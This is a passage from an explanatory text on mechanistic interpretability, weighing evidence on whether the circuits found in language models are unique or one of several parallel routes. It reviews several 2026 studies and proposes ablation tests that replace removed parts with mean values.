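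This shows that different lists of heads can implement the same algorithm. It doesn't show that each trained model has only one subnetwork for the task, because the comparison is between stages of training, not between searches of the same network. With a figure of 50%, there could also be another route. Tigges and colleagues studied only one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

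Other evidence is mixed. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples of examples overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the directions computed from them for steering the model's behaviour were nearly identical, with similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 out of 1. Fragments of the same mechanism would be expected to produce this result, but averaging over many features would also hide some differences. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which tested one model on one task, found that circuits from different analytic choices were more stable than random sets of the same size but functionally almost uncorrelated (a kappa of 0.0146). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence for real parallel routes, including several circuits in Llama-2 7B that write the answer at the same time when the model reasons step by step.

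A more direct test would be to remove the parts unique to each subnetwork from the full model, first separately and then together. If the subnetworks are separate mechanisms, removing either set should do little harm, and removing both should do a lot. If they are fragments of one mechanism, the harm should build up gradually as more parts are removed. The removed parts should be replaced with mean or matched values, because setting them to zero could itself cause damage.

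How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that people may need an explanation only to predict or control a network, and physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. But someone who removes a subnetwork to disable a behaviour needs to know about the alternatives, because one of them may still produce the behaviour.
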